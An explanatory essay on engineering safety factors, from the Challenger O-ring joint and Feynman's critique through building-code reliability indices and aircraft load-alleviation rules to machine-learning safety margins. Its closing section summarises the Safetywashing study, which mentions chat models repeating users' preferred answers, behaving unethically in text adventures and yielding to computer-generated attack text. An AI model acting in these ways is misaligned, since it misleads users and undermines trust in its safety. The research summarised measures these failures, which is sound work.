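A booster's casing was a stack of steel cylinders. At each joint, the rim of one cylinder fitted into a slot in the next, and two rubber O-rings ran around the joint, the second behind the first as a backup. Putty filled the space between the joint and the burning fuel. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to push on the putty, compressing the air behind it and forcing the first ring into the gap.

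If the joint worked as designed, hot gas would never reach the rubber O-rings. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected gas to touch the rings, let alone burn them, according to the commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*. The design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant the rings were under more than the expected load.

A strength test in 1977 had already shown that the joint didn't behave as designed. Thiokol filled a casing with water at about 1.5 times the pressure of a burning motor, and the steel held. But the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called for a redesign, while Thiokol's engineers doubted that the movement would cause significant problems. By 1982, Marshall's managers had accepted that they could not rely on the second ring once the pressure passed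 40 per cent of its expected maximum. NASA reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and in March 1983 it waived the requirement for a backup.

### The claim and Feynman's objection

After the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, one O-ring had 0.053 inches of erosion. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still sealed, and Marshall's problem report concluded that the damage need not delay future launches.

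Another figure came from flight 51-C, in January 1985, when erosion reached a depth of one-third of a ring's radius. In an earlier experiment, engineers had to cut a ring to a depth of one full radius before it failed, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report (1986), the physicist Richard Feynman called this a strange use of the term "safety factor". He gave the example of a bridge designed to carry a certain load without its beams bending permanently or cracking. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed. "There was no safety factor at all", he wrote, even though the bridge is still standing. The O-rings were not designed to erode, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

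The size of the factor also depended on which case of erosion officials compared with which test. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, told the commission that the margin was "a factor of two and a half". The commission's executive director, Alton Keel, replied that NASA's earlier flight reviews had relied on a margin of only about 5 per cent.

| Erosion | Cut used for comparison | Ratio |
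|---|---|---|
| One third of the radius (flight 51-C) | One radius | 3 |
| 0.053 inches, deepest found between casing segments | 0.125 inches | 2.4 |
| 0.090 inches, calculated maximum | 0.095 inches | 1.06 |
| 0.171 inches, found in a nozzle joint (flight 51-B) | 0.125 inches | 0.73 |

### What the ratio left out

The claim had some basis, because engineers had measured how much damage a ring could tolerate, much as a laboratory measures how much load a beam can carry. The rings would have had a large margin if erosion could never go deeper than a third of the radius and if a ring could fail only by losing too much rubber, but nobody had established either condition.

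To predict the depth of erosion, engineers used a model in which a jet of hot gas struck the ring. They calculated the heat from fairly sound physics, but took the relation between heat and lost rubber from a curve fitted to data on a similar material:

erosion ∝ heat^0.58

By this formula, erosion three times as deep would take about 6.6 times as much heat. However, some of the data points lay at twice the fitted curve and others at half. If the ring on flight 51-C lay on the curve and a later ring lay at twice the curve, doubling the heat would be enough to erode the later ring to a full radius. If the ring on 51-C lay at half the curve, the heat of that flight could have eroded another ring four times as deeply, which is more than a radius.

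No one could put an upper limit on the heat either, because the strength of the jet depended on holes in the putty. Before each flight, technicians checked for leaks by pumping air between the two O-rings. This air blew some of the holes in the putty, so the test of the seal's capacity added to the demand on it. When technicians raised the test pressure at the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch (psi), the share of flights with damage or leakage there rose from 12 to 56 per cent. At 200 psi it reached 88 per cent. Thiokol and NASA knew that higher pressure made more holes, but they raised it because at low pressure the putty could hide a ring that did not seal.

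An O-ring could also fail with most of its rubber intact. As the joint opened at ignition, the ring had to spring outwards to stay in contact with the metal, which was harder when the rubber was cold and stiff. Thiokol tested this in 1985 by squeezing a ring between metal plates and then moving the plates apart. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In flight, Thiokol expected the second ring to seal reliably only in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition. A test of how deeply a ring could be cut had little bearing on whether it would move quickly enough.

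When engineers opened the nozzle joint from flight 51-B in June 1985, they found that the first ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. Mulloy explained that the maximum of 0.090 inches applied only to a ring that sealed. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, suggested that the result should have cast doubt on the analysis of the other joints too. Mulloy answered that a weak leak check had missed a ring that could never have sealed, and that later checks used a higher pressure. This may well explain that ring, but it doesn't fix the flaw in the model, which assumed that the seal worked when calculating how badly it could be damaged.

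### The night before the launch

In July 1985 Mulloy made the nozzle damage a formal constraint on launching, then waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's. The night before that launch, with about 26°F forecast for the morning, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a Shuttle had flown. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, feared that cold rings would seal too slowly, but he couldn't quantify the concern when NASA asked him to.

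Thiokol's managers conferred privately, then recommended launching. Jerry Mason testified in the commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* that one point that impressed them was that a ring with a cut 0.125 inches deep would still seal. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, said afterwards that the company had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night it had tried to prove that the motor would fail. Feynman pointed out that Thiokol could not have proved this, since the other five joints of the same kind held the next day.

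The flight records contained better evidence. NASA and Thiokol managers compared the temperatures of only the flights that had damaged rings and saw no pattern. Including the undamaged flights would have revealed one. Heat had damaged rings on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below.

The Shuttle's 24 earlier flights were weak evidence of safety. Feynman reported that about one in 25 solid rockets had failed. If the Shuttle had the same chance of being lost on each flight, it would still have had a 38 per cent chance of surviving 24 in a row.

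### Cracks in the turbine blades

Feynman found similar reasoning about the Shuttle's main engines, which had played no part in the accident. NASA had originally certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run twice that long without failure. It later applied the rule to parts, and then relaxed it for the turbine blades in a fuel pump. The earliest known crack in those blades came after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that time the limit. Under the original rule, the limit would have been half that, about 690 seconds. Later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds, well before the limit NASA had set.

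Defenders of the limit pointed to a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, but two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. The defenders also argued that a crack was not a failure, because a cracked blade would take longer than one mission to break and inspectors could replace it between flights. Feynman conceded that this might be true, since three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades and none had broken.

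This second argument resembles the damage tolerance approach used for airliners. Under that approach a cracked structure can have a real margin, so Feynman's verdict on the bridge is too strong as a general rule. The Federal Aviation Administration was considering allowing for crack growth in engines, but only where tested materials and established models supported the calculation. Feynman judged that the Shuttle's engines met none of these conditions. The O-rings were even further from meeting them, because a seal could burn through within a single flight, when nobody could inspect it.

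### Margins set before use and margins inferred from survival

An airliner's designers define failure and state the expected load and required factor before they test the structure, so the structure can fail the test, as the A380's wing did. The O-ring factor came from dividing the damage a ring could survive by the damage it had survived. If those are the right quantities, any flight that returns safely will give a ratio above one, so the factor can't warn of danger until a vehicle is lost.

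Survival can still be useful evidence, as it was for the Air Corps' factor of 1.5, but those aircraft returned undamaged and instruments had recorded their loads. The Shuttle's seals were burnt by a jet of hot gas that nobody had measured. According to the commission, NASA and Thiokol responded by increasing the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

The board that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Columbia in 2003 was stricter about the rings that attached the boosters to the external tank. The weak metal came from a ring that had already flown, and it was representative of rings still in use, but the board did not accept those flights as proof of strength. It said two rings, serial numbers 15 and 16, could not be used as they were, and told NASA to replace all the deficient material.

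### The audit of waivers

The weak rings had prompted the audit by Raju and colleagues. It covered the Shuttle's orbiter, external tank, boosters, engines and other equipment, as well as the X-43 hypersonic research aircraft and the Swift space telescope.

| Project | Required factor | Waivers in force at the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Orbiter | 1.4 | None |
| External tank | 1.25 to 1.4 | None |
| Other Shuttle equipment | 1.4 | Five (NASA later ended three) |
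| X-43 | 1.5 | None |
| Swift | 1.4 | None |

The orbiter had no waivers because its engineers either strengthened a weak part or restricted the flight. When they found a negative margin in Columbia's tail in 1999, they changed its ascent path to reduce the load. They lifted the restriction after estimating the load better from flight measurements.

The external tank had no waivers because the project had lowered the requirement itself. Steady, predictable loads needed a factor of only 1.25 and other loads needed 1.4, so a part whose load was 80 per cent steady needed 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 1.28. Raju and colleagues thought the reduction for steady pressure was justified, because flight experience, manufacturing data, models and tests all supported it. They still wanted NASA to record such changes as exceptions, so that other engineers could see the reasons. Otherwise, a project could have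 fewer waivers simply because it had relaxed its requirements.

They also objected to the common justification that the loads were well known. NASA had already used it to reduce the factor from 1.5 to 1.4, so a project could not use it again to go below 1.4. Under their rule against treating a waiver as a precedent, each waiver should prompt a repair, but Mulloy's waivers had left the O-ring joint unchanged.

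### Why a factor of 2.0 does not replace a test

Some NASA projects skipped strength tests and designed to a higher factor instead, usually 2.0. Zipay and colleagues call that factor an unacceptable reason not to test. They trace the practice partly to some Air Force payloads early in the Shuttle programme. These had already passed tests to ultimate load but needed modifications to fit the orbiter, and engineers agreed to approve the modifications by analysis with a factor of 2.0. Engineers then used the same factor for structures that nobody had tested, and this became an unwritten rule.

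Raju and colleagues, by contrast, recommend higher factors where hardware will be qualified by analysis alone, and wanted NASA's standard to suggest a value. Swift used 2.0 for such parts, and the Goddard Space Flight Center recommended 2.6. Their position is compatible with the stricter one if the higher factor is a precaution for parts that are impractical to test. A higher factor will cover a stress calculation that is 30 per cent too low, but Zipay and colleagues point out that it cannot make up for a mistaken idea of how load travels through the structure. Thiokol's analysis of the booster joint made that kind of error. It predicted that pressure would close the gap, so doubling the pressure in the calculation would probably have shown the gap closing further. The engineers filled a real casing with water and found that the gap opened.

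## Building codes and flight controls: margins set by probability

Two structures with the same factor of safety can have very different chances of failing. A factor compares one load with one strength, but snow is heavier in some winters than in others, and beams from the same mill break at slightly different loads. Modern building code committees set their factors by working back from an acceptable chance of failure. Aviation regulators do something similar for aircraft whose control systems reduce the load on the structure. Both methods require engineers to know how widely load and strength vary, as well as their typical values.

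### The reliability index

Suppose the strength of a structure and the load on it each follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and are independent, so a weak structure is no more likely than a strong one to meet a heavy load. The structure fails if strength minus load is negative.

The mean of this gap is the mean strength minus the mean load. Its spread depends on both quantities. The variance of a quantity is the square of its standard deviation (σ), and the variance of the gap is the sum of the two variances. Dividing the mean gap by its standard deviation gives the reliability index, β:

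β = (mean strength − mean load) ÷ √(σ_strength² + σ_load²)

The reliability index is the number of standard deviations between the average outcome and failure. If strength and load are independent and normally distributed, the gap between them is also normally distributed, so a table of the bell curve can be used to convert the index into a probability of failure.

Take a mean strength of 150 kN and a mean load of 100 kN, with standard deviations of 15 and 10 kN:

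β = (150 − 100) ÷ √(15² + 10²) = 50 ÷ 18.03 = 2.77

The probability of failure is about 1 in 360. If the builder halves both standard deviations, the index doubles to 5.55 and the probability falls to about 1 in 70 million. The ratio of mean strength to mean load is 1.5 in both cases.

Raising the mean strength to 200 kN with the original standard deviations also gives an index of 5.55, but the ratio of means is then 2.0. Stronger parts usually vary more in absolute terms. If the standard deviation of strength rises from 15 to 20 kN, the index is only 4.47, a failure probability of about 1 in 260,000. Aircraft builders can therefore keep a low factor if they control quality strictly.

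The larger standard deviation has more influence on the index because the formula squares both. In the first example, halving the standard deviation of strength alone raises the index to 4.0, while halving that of the load alone raises it to 3.16. In practice, the load is often more variable than the strength. In *Probabilistic Structural Integrity* (2018), Zentuti, Booker and colleagues compare typical variation in several engineering quantities and suggest that controlling loads and service conditions may improve reliability more than controlling materials and manufacturing.

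### Separate factors for load and strength

An engineer who designs an ordinary floor beam doesn't calculate an index. The code's authors have already done so for many typical beams and converted the results into factors. American engineers call this load and resistance factor design, and European codes use a similar system of "partial factors". The designer increases each load, reduces the strength, and checks that the reduced strength is still sufficient:

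resistance factor × nominal strength ≥ sum of (load factor × nominal load)

For many steel beams in the United States, the resistance factor is 0.9. The load factors are commonly 1.2 for dead load (the weight of the building itself) and 1.6 for live load (such as people and furniture). A beam with 80 kN of dead load and 20 kN of live load needs a strength of (1.2 × 80 + 1.6 × 20) ÷ 0.9 = 142 kN. With 20 kN of dead load and 80 kN of live load, it needs 169 kN, although the total load is still 100 kN. NASA likewise set a lower factor for the steady loads on the Shuttle's external tank.

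A simplified calculation shows how a target index determines a load factor and a resistance factor. Suppose the target index in the first example is 3.0. The mean strength must then exceed the mean load by 3 × 18.03, or about 54 kN. This amount is divided between load and strength in proportion to their variances, 100 and 225. The load's share is about 17 kN, which is added to the mean load of 100 kN to give a design load of 117 kN and a load factor of 1.17. The required mean strength is 154 kN, so the resistance factor is 117 ÷ 154, or 0.76.

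| Standard deviation of load | Load factor | Resistance factor | Required mean strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kN | 1.17 | 0.76 | 154 kN |
| 25 kN | 1.64 | 0.88 | 187 kN |

When the load varies more, the load factor rises and the resistance factor moves closer to 1. Real codes use different numbers from these because they apply their factors to nominal values, which may already be conservative.

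Calculating a separate pair of factors for every beam would defeat the purpose of having a code. *Reliability Requirements* explains that the factors are based on general assumptions about uncertainties and consequences, and correspond to the required reliability over a range of design situations. Some beams will therefore be safer than the target and others less safe.

The American load factors come from a study that the National Bureau of Standards (1980) published for the national standard on building loads, then called A58. In *Probability Based Load Criteria*, Galambos, Ellingwood and colleagues (1982) describe how they chose a method for calculating reliability, collected statistics on loads and strengths, and assessed the reliability of designs under the existing rules. Calibration, which sets new factors to match the reliability of accepted designs, makes safety more uniform between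 materials and types of load, but the target still reflects some of the judgment behind the old factors.

Snow loads show a problem with using a single factor everywhere. The 1980 study set a load factor of 1.6 to cover the difference between the largest snow load expected in 50 years and the load needed for adequate safety. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?*, the factor was based on the average behaviour of snow at eight locations, so it was bound to be too high in some regions and too low in others. Suppose two towns both have a 50-year snow load of 1 kN per square metre, but to meet the safety target, roofs must hold 1.3 kN per square metre in one town and 2.0 in the other. Roofs designed for 1.6 will be stronger than necessary in the first town and too weak in the second. The 2022 edition of the American standard, now called ASCE 7, instead gives snow loads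 that already meet the reliability target at each site.

### American and European targets

For ordinary buildings, ASCE 7-22 sets a target index of 3.0 against ductile failure, in which the structure bends noticeably before it breaks. STRUCTURE magazine gives the corresponding probability of failure as 3 in 100,000 a year. On the bell curve, an index of 3.0 means a failure probability of about 1 in 740. The two figures agree if the index refers to a service life of 50 years, since 1 in 740 spread over 50 years is roughly 3 in 100,000 a year.

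EN 1990, the European standard on the basis of structural design, has a target reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings. This means a probability of failure of about 7 in 100,000 over that period, about one nineteenth of the American figure.

These probabilities depend on the distributions used to calculate them, and the two codes need not assume the same ones, so the difference doesn't mean that European buildings collapse one nineteenth as often. Small differences in the distributions matter at probabilities this low. If the true standard deviation of the gap is 10 per cent larger than assumed, an index of 3.8 becomes 3.45 and the probability of failure nearly quadruples. Calculated indices are more reliable for comparing designs based on the same assumptions.

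Statistics alone can't determine the reliability target. In a retrospective on the 1980 study, NIST, the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, described code writers as answering the question "How safe is safe enough?" on behalf of society. One way to answer it, described in the Joint Committee on Structural Safety's guidance *Target Reliability*, is to optimise the target by weighing the cost of more material in the right places against the reduction in expected loss. According to the guidance, this works mainly where the losses are economic, rather than deaths, injuries or cultural damage.

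### NASA's model of a lower factor

Zipay and colleagues compared safety factors of 1.5 and 1.4 using a bell-curve model, which can also show the effect of a larger cut in the factor. In the model, every airframe breaks at exactly ultimate load, and the probabilities are for a single load event.

If limit load lies at three standard deviations, a factor of 1.5 puts ultimate load at 4.5 and a factor of 1.25 puts it at 3.75. The probability of exceeding it rises from about 1 in 294,000 to 1 in 11,300, or 26 times. A designer would have to accept this increase for the tenth or so of structural weight that the lower factor saves. The increase depends heavily on where limit load lies:

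| Limit load, in standard deviations | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.25 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 160 | 4.6 times |
| 3 | 1 in 294,000 | 1 in 11,300 | 26 times |
| 4 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 3.5 million | 290 times |

The same safety factor of 1.5 can mean a failure probability of 1 in 740 or 1 in a billion, depending on how often the aircraft reaches limit load.

Zipay and colleagues also make an assumption they don't list. They multiply the number of standard deviations by the factor of safety, which is correct only if the mean load is zero. That suits gusts that push up as often as down, but an aircraft's wings already carry 1g in level flight. Suppose the mean load is 1g, the standard deviation is 0.5g, and the limit load is 2.5g, three standard deviations above the mean. With a factor of 1.5, the ultimate load is 3.75g, which is 5.5 standard deviations above the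 mean. With a factor of 1.25, it is 3.125g, which is 4.25 above. Lowering the factor now makes failure about 560 times as likely, although both probabilities are lower than with a mean of zero. The model therefore shows that risk rises steeply as the factor falls, but 26 is not a reliable estimate of the increase.

Zipay and colleagues suggest that the model gives an upper bound on the chance of failure, presumably because many real airframes are stronger than required. It is an upper bound only if inspection catches every airframe that is too weak, as they assume. If strengths instead varied around ultimate load with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, the chance of failure at a factor of 1.5 would be about 1.7 times as high. The model covers only overload, but they note separately that a lower factor raises the everyday stress in an airframe and so affects its fatigue life.

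### Aircraft whose control systems reduce the load

Some aircraft have load alleviation systems, which detect a gust or a hard manoeuvre and move the control surfaces to reduce wing bending. The Dassault Falcon 6X business jet has one, according to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2022). Designers can then use lower limit loads and build a lighter structure, but that structure may be too weak if the system fails in rough air.

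European and American regulators let the required factor depend on how likely a system failure is. Requiring the full factor of 1.5 with the system switched off would give up most of the weight saving. EASA's *K25.1 General* (2005), in Appendix K of Europe's airworthiness code, sets out the European scale. For more than twenty years, the FAA imposed similar requirements on one aircraft model at a time, including the Falcon 6X.

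The FAA made them a general rule, 25.302, in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024. The rule contains the numerical scale, as two graphs, and a general duty to account for systems and their failures. In 2022 the agency had proposed simpler criteria, some of them stricter. Manufacturers and foreign regulators asked it to match the European text instead, so that each design would not have to meet two sets of requirements. The FAA largely agreed, because the existing formulas had provided a satisfactory level of safety.

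While the load alleviation system is working, the usual factor of 1.5 applies to the loads that remain. Engineers also have to investigate what happens somewhat beyond limit load. A control surface at the end of its travel, for example, can't offset any more of a gust, so the load on the wing may start to rise faster.

The first graph covers the moment of failure, including the pilot's response. The factor is 1.5 for failures with a probability of 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) or more per flight hour, and declines to 1.25 at 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion). The second covers the rest of the flight, when the aircraft might meet a severe gust without the system's help. Here the factor depends on Q, the probability of being in the failed state:

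Q = average hours spent in the failed state × probability of the failure per hour

The factor declines in a straight line from 1.5 at a Q of 10⁻⁵ to 1.0 at 10⁻⁹ when Q is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose the limit load on a wing fitting is 100 kN with the system working and 120 kN without it. The fitting must hold 150 kN in normal operation. If the system fails once in 10 million hours and stays failed for an average of one hour, Q is 10⁻⁷ and the factor is 1.25. The fitting must then hold 1.25 × 120 = 150 kN, so it just passes. If the failure goes unnoticed for 100 hours on average, Q is 10⁻⁵, the factor is 1.5 and the same fitting needs a strength of 180 kN. The manufacturer can add metal, make the system more reliable or find its failures sooner.

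Several provisions limit how far a manufacturer can rely on the scale. A system that fails more than once in 1,000 hours gets no reduction in the second factor, however short its failures are. The crew must receive a warning if a failure leaves the aircraft with a factor below 1.25. Both codes let designers account for restrictions on the rest of the flight, such as a lower speed. If an airline wants to take off with a known fault in the system, the structure must meet the requirements with that fault and after any further failure.

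The American rule also covers any other design loads that a system is specifically meant to reduce. The European text doesn't mention these loads. They probably include those from the rudder reversals added after Flight 587, so manufacturers that rely on software to limit the rudder will have to consider what happens when the software fails.

### Should probabilities replace factors?

On this scale, a designer who can show a lower probability of failure may use less metal. But the lowest probabilities on the scale are too low to measure directly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to accumulate a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate these probabilities from the failure rates of components. If each of two independent computers fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. But if one in a thousand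 failures has a cause that disables both computers, such as a shared software error, the chance is about 10⁻⁸, a hundred times as high.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that probabilities of this kind can't replace safety factors. His paper *Safe Design* (2006) distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are unknown or too imprecise. He writes that, according to standard accounts of structural mechanics, a safety factor compensates for five sources of failure: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, imperfect theory of a failure mechanism, unknown failure mechanisms and human error. Statistics can often describe variation in loads and materials. The other three sources are errors in the theory or its application, and it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

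Data on extreme loads and material properties are also scarce, so engineers often can't tell which of several distributions fits best, because the candidates differ mainly in their tails. Suppose a structure has a strength of exactly 150 kN and its load has a mean of 100 kN and a standard deviation of 10 kN. If the load is normally distributed, the chance of failure is about 1 in 3.5 million. If it follows a Gumbel distribution, a common choice for the largest load in a year, the chance is about 1 in 1,100.

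People may also behave differently when a design is safer, and so change the load. Hansson cites research in which drivers went faster or braked later when their cars had better brakes. An engineer can't assign a meaningful probability to such reactions before anyone has used the design.

Hansson illustrates the argument with a ship whose builder calculates that it is practically unsinkable. The calculated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. He thinks a good engineer should still include them, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would be disastrous. The argument is persuasive for lifeboats, which are cheap compared with a ship, but it doesn't tell an engineer how much to spend on protection against an error that nobody can estimate.

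Hansson still sees a role for probabilities. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, call the two approaches complementary: probabilistic analysis is useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures, while safety factors deal with dangers that can't be given a meaningful probability. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sort 24 principles of safety engineering into four groups. Safety reserves are only one group; the others are inherently safe design (removing the hazard), safe failure and procedural safeguards. Möller and Hansson argue that distinguishing risk from uncertainty helps explain important aspects of these methods.

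Supporters of probabilistic design reply that safety factors deal with uncertainty badly. Zentuti and colleagues note that some engineers call them "factors of ignorance", and argue that they can lead to designs that fail too often or waste material. In one of their examples, a steel foot pedal had to be 33 mm deep under a conventional safety factor of 3, but only 22 mm deep under a probabilistic analysis. If the width stays the same and bending strength varies with the square of the depth, the thinner pedal has a conventional factor of only about 1.3. Its safety depends on how well the analysis represented the forces that drivers apply, including in an emergency.

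Zentuti and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs much more information than a factor does, and they cite the view that engineers should use it only when they have all the necessary statistics. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe safety factors as a way of drawing reasonable conclusions from incomplete data. They see a factor as a method for making a decision, not a criterion of whether the decision is right. This fits building codes, in which specialists calculate probabilities once and designers then use simple factors.

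A more ambitious reply is that engineers can give their own uncertainty a probability. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, holds that a Bayesian approach, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, should in principle be able to cover all the uncertainties involved. The earlier example shows how much this can change a result. With the smaller standard deviations of 7.5 and 5 kN, the chance of failure was about 1 in 70 million. Suppose the method of calculating strength is itself uncertain, with a standard deviation of 15 kN:

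β = 50 ÷ √(7.5² + 5² + 15²) = 50 ÷ 17.5 = 2.86

The chance of failure is now about 1 in 470. This answers part of Hansson's objection, because a calculation can allow for its own errors if engineers know roughly how large they are. Engineers can estimate this by comparing predictions with tests, as Airbus did with the A380. But any probability assigned to a failure mechanism that nobody has thought of would be largely a guess. Vrouwenvelder acknowledges that engineers in practice still use other safeguards, including robust design.

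A safety factor doesn't reliably protect against unknown mechanisms either. Extra strength helps when the load is higher or the part weaker than expected, as it did for the two Airbus aircraft that survived rudder reversals before Flight 587. It helped much less against the Comet's fatigue cracks. Hansson's argument therefore supports separate barriers more strongly than a larger margin within the first calculation, because barriers such as lifeboats can still work when that calculation is wrong.

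The FAA faced a practical version of this dispute when it wrote rule 25.302. Bombardier, Airbus and Canada's regulator wanted the rule to exclude any single failure that a manufacturer could show to be extremely improbable, while Boeing agreed with the FAA that it should cover all single failures. The FAA kept them all in, citing its long-standing position that no single failure counts as extremely improbable. The manufacturer must assume the failure will happen, however low its calculated probability, and show that the structure can withstand the resulting loads.

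## Safety reserves for machine learning: the proposal and its critics

Möller and Hansson identified four groups of engineering safety principles, one of which, safety reserves, includes the factor of safety. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) asked what each group would mean for programs that learn from examples. Varshney developed the proposal further with Homa Alemzadeh in 2017.

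### Varshney's safety factor

Developers usually train a model to minimize its average error on a set of examples. This reduces risk, which is the expected severity of harm. But Varshney distinguishes risk from uncertainty, as Hansson does, and defines safety as the reduction of both. An unwanted outcome counts as harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold, so a wrong diagnosis may qualify but a badly compressed video does not.

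A model with a low average error can still do badly for the patients it serves. Its training examples may come from different people or include no cases of a rare condition. A doctor who uses the model for only a few patients can also be unlucky, even if it does well over thousands. Varshney therefore proposes judging a model by its worst case. Let θ stand for what the developers don't know, such as which population the patients will come from. R(h, θ) is the risk of model h under θ, and R*(θ) is the lowest risk any model could have reached if its developers had known θ.

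safety factor = the largest value, over all θ, of R(h, θ) ÷ R*(θ)

safety margin = the largest value, over all θ, of R(h, θ) − R*(θ)

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two diagnostic models and doesn't know which of two populations its patients will resemble.

| | Error, population 1 | Error, population 2 | Safety factor | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attainable | 2% | 10% | 1.0 | 0 |
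| Model A | 2% | 16% | 1.6 | 6 points |
| Model B | 5% | 12% | 2.5 | 3 points |

Lower values are better, unlike with a structural safety factor. Model A has the better factor here, but model B has the better margin. If all the training examples came from population 1, ordinary training would also favour A, and the hospital would learn about the 16 per cent only after population 2 arrived.

More importantly, Varshney's formulas compare a model with the best model anyone could have built, whereas structural formulas compare a wing's strength with a load it has to carry. If the hospital can tolerate errors in at most 8 per cent of cases, even a model with a perfect factor of 1.0 is unacceptable for population 2. The worst case also covers only the values of θ that someone thought to include, just as the design loads for Flight 587's fin covered only the listed manoeuvres.

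Varshney also describes a safety factor for fairness, which does include an outside requirement. It divides the expected harm to a protected group, such as a racial minority, by the expected harm to everyone else. He suggests a minimum for this ratio, such as 4/5, but that seems to be the wrong way round, because a minimum would allow the protected group to suffer three times as much harm as others. A ratio of harms needs a maximum. The four-fifths rule in American employment law sets a minimum because it compares rates of favourable outcomes, such as hiring.

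Varshney's other three strategies don't depend on a ratio. For inherently safe design, he recommends using models that people can interpret and leaving out data with no causal connection to the outcome. Procedural safeguards include software that warns inexperienced users about mistakes, and open data that outsiders can audit. For safe failure, a model can decline to answer and pass the case to a person. Models usually do this when a case is near the boundary between two answers, but Varshney points out that distance from the boundary means little where there were no training examples. He would send every rare combination of features to a person, whatever the model's apparent confidence. This resembles the separate barriers, such as lifeboats, that Hansson's argument supports.

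Later researchers kept the word "margin" but changed what it measures. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) follows Varshney's four strategies and describes the safety margin as the difference between a model's performance in training and on the road. By that measure, a model that recognises 60 per cent of pedestrians in training and 58 per cent on the road does better than one that recognises 99 and 95 per cent. A large gap is a useful warning that training results won't carry over, but a small one doesn't show that a car is safe. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the term to agents that learn by trial and error. It leaves open how accurate margins from a simulator would be in the real world, and whether deliberate attacks on an agent would reduce them.

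### How closely safety scores follow capability

Varshney's proposal assumes that developers can improve safety by improving a model's performance in the right way. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether popular safety benchmarks (standard tests of properties such as truthfulness or fairness) measure anything beyond general capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

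They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score:

1. They collected the models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same mean and spread.
2. They found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation.
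3. They used those weights to add up each model's results. The scores ran from −7.56 for a very small model to 4.85 for one of the largest.

They then compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means there is no consistent relation. On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer result.

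| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attack text | −0.28 |
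| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, chemical | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table followed general capability at least as closely as an ordinary capability benchmark does. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with general capability.

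Small choices in a metric can make a large difference. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. Ren and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the Brier score into two parts:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

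This form applies to a model that always states the same confidence, and lower scores are better. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and states 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time but states 85 per cent confidence scores 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06. The second model scores better despite its worse calibration because the formula also rewards accuracy.

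Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability, and that developers claim progress in safety only when a model's safety has improved by more than its capability would predict. They want safety researchers to concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve. They also deny that greater capability makes AI safer overall, because the same models that avoid more misconceptions also contain more knowledge about weapons.

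### What later studies found

These results are from 2024 and cover models much weaker than today's. A companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, cautioned that the correlations could change. TruthfulQA scores had correlated less closely with capability among weaker models, and the researchers thought sycophancy might also become more closely correlated as models improved. They excluded benchmarks that only test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, because nobody tries to raise those scores.

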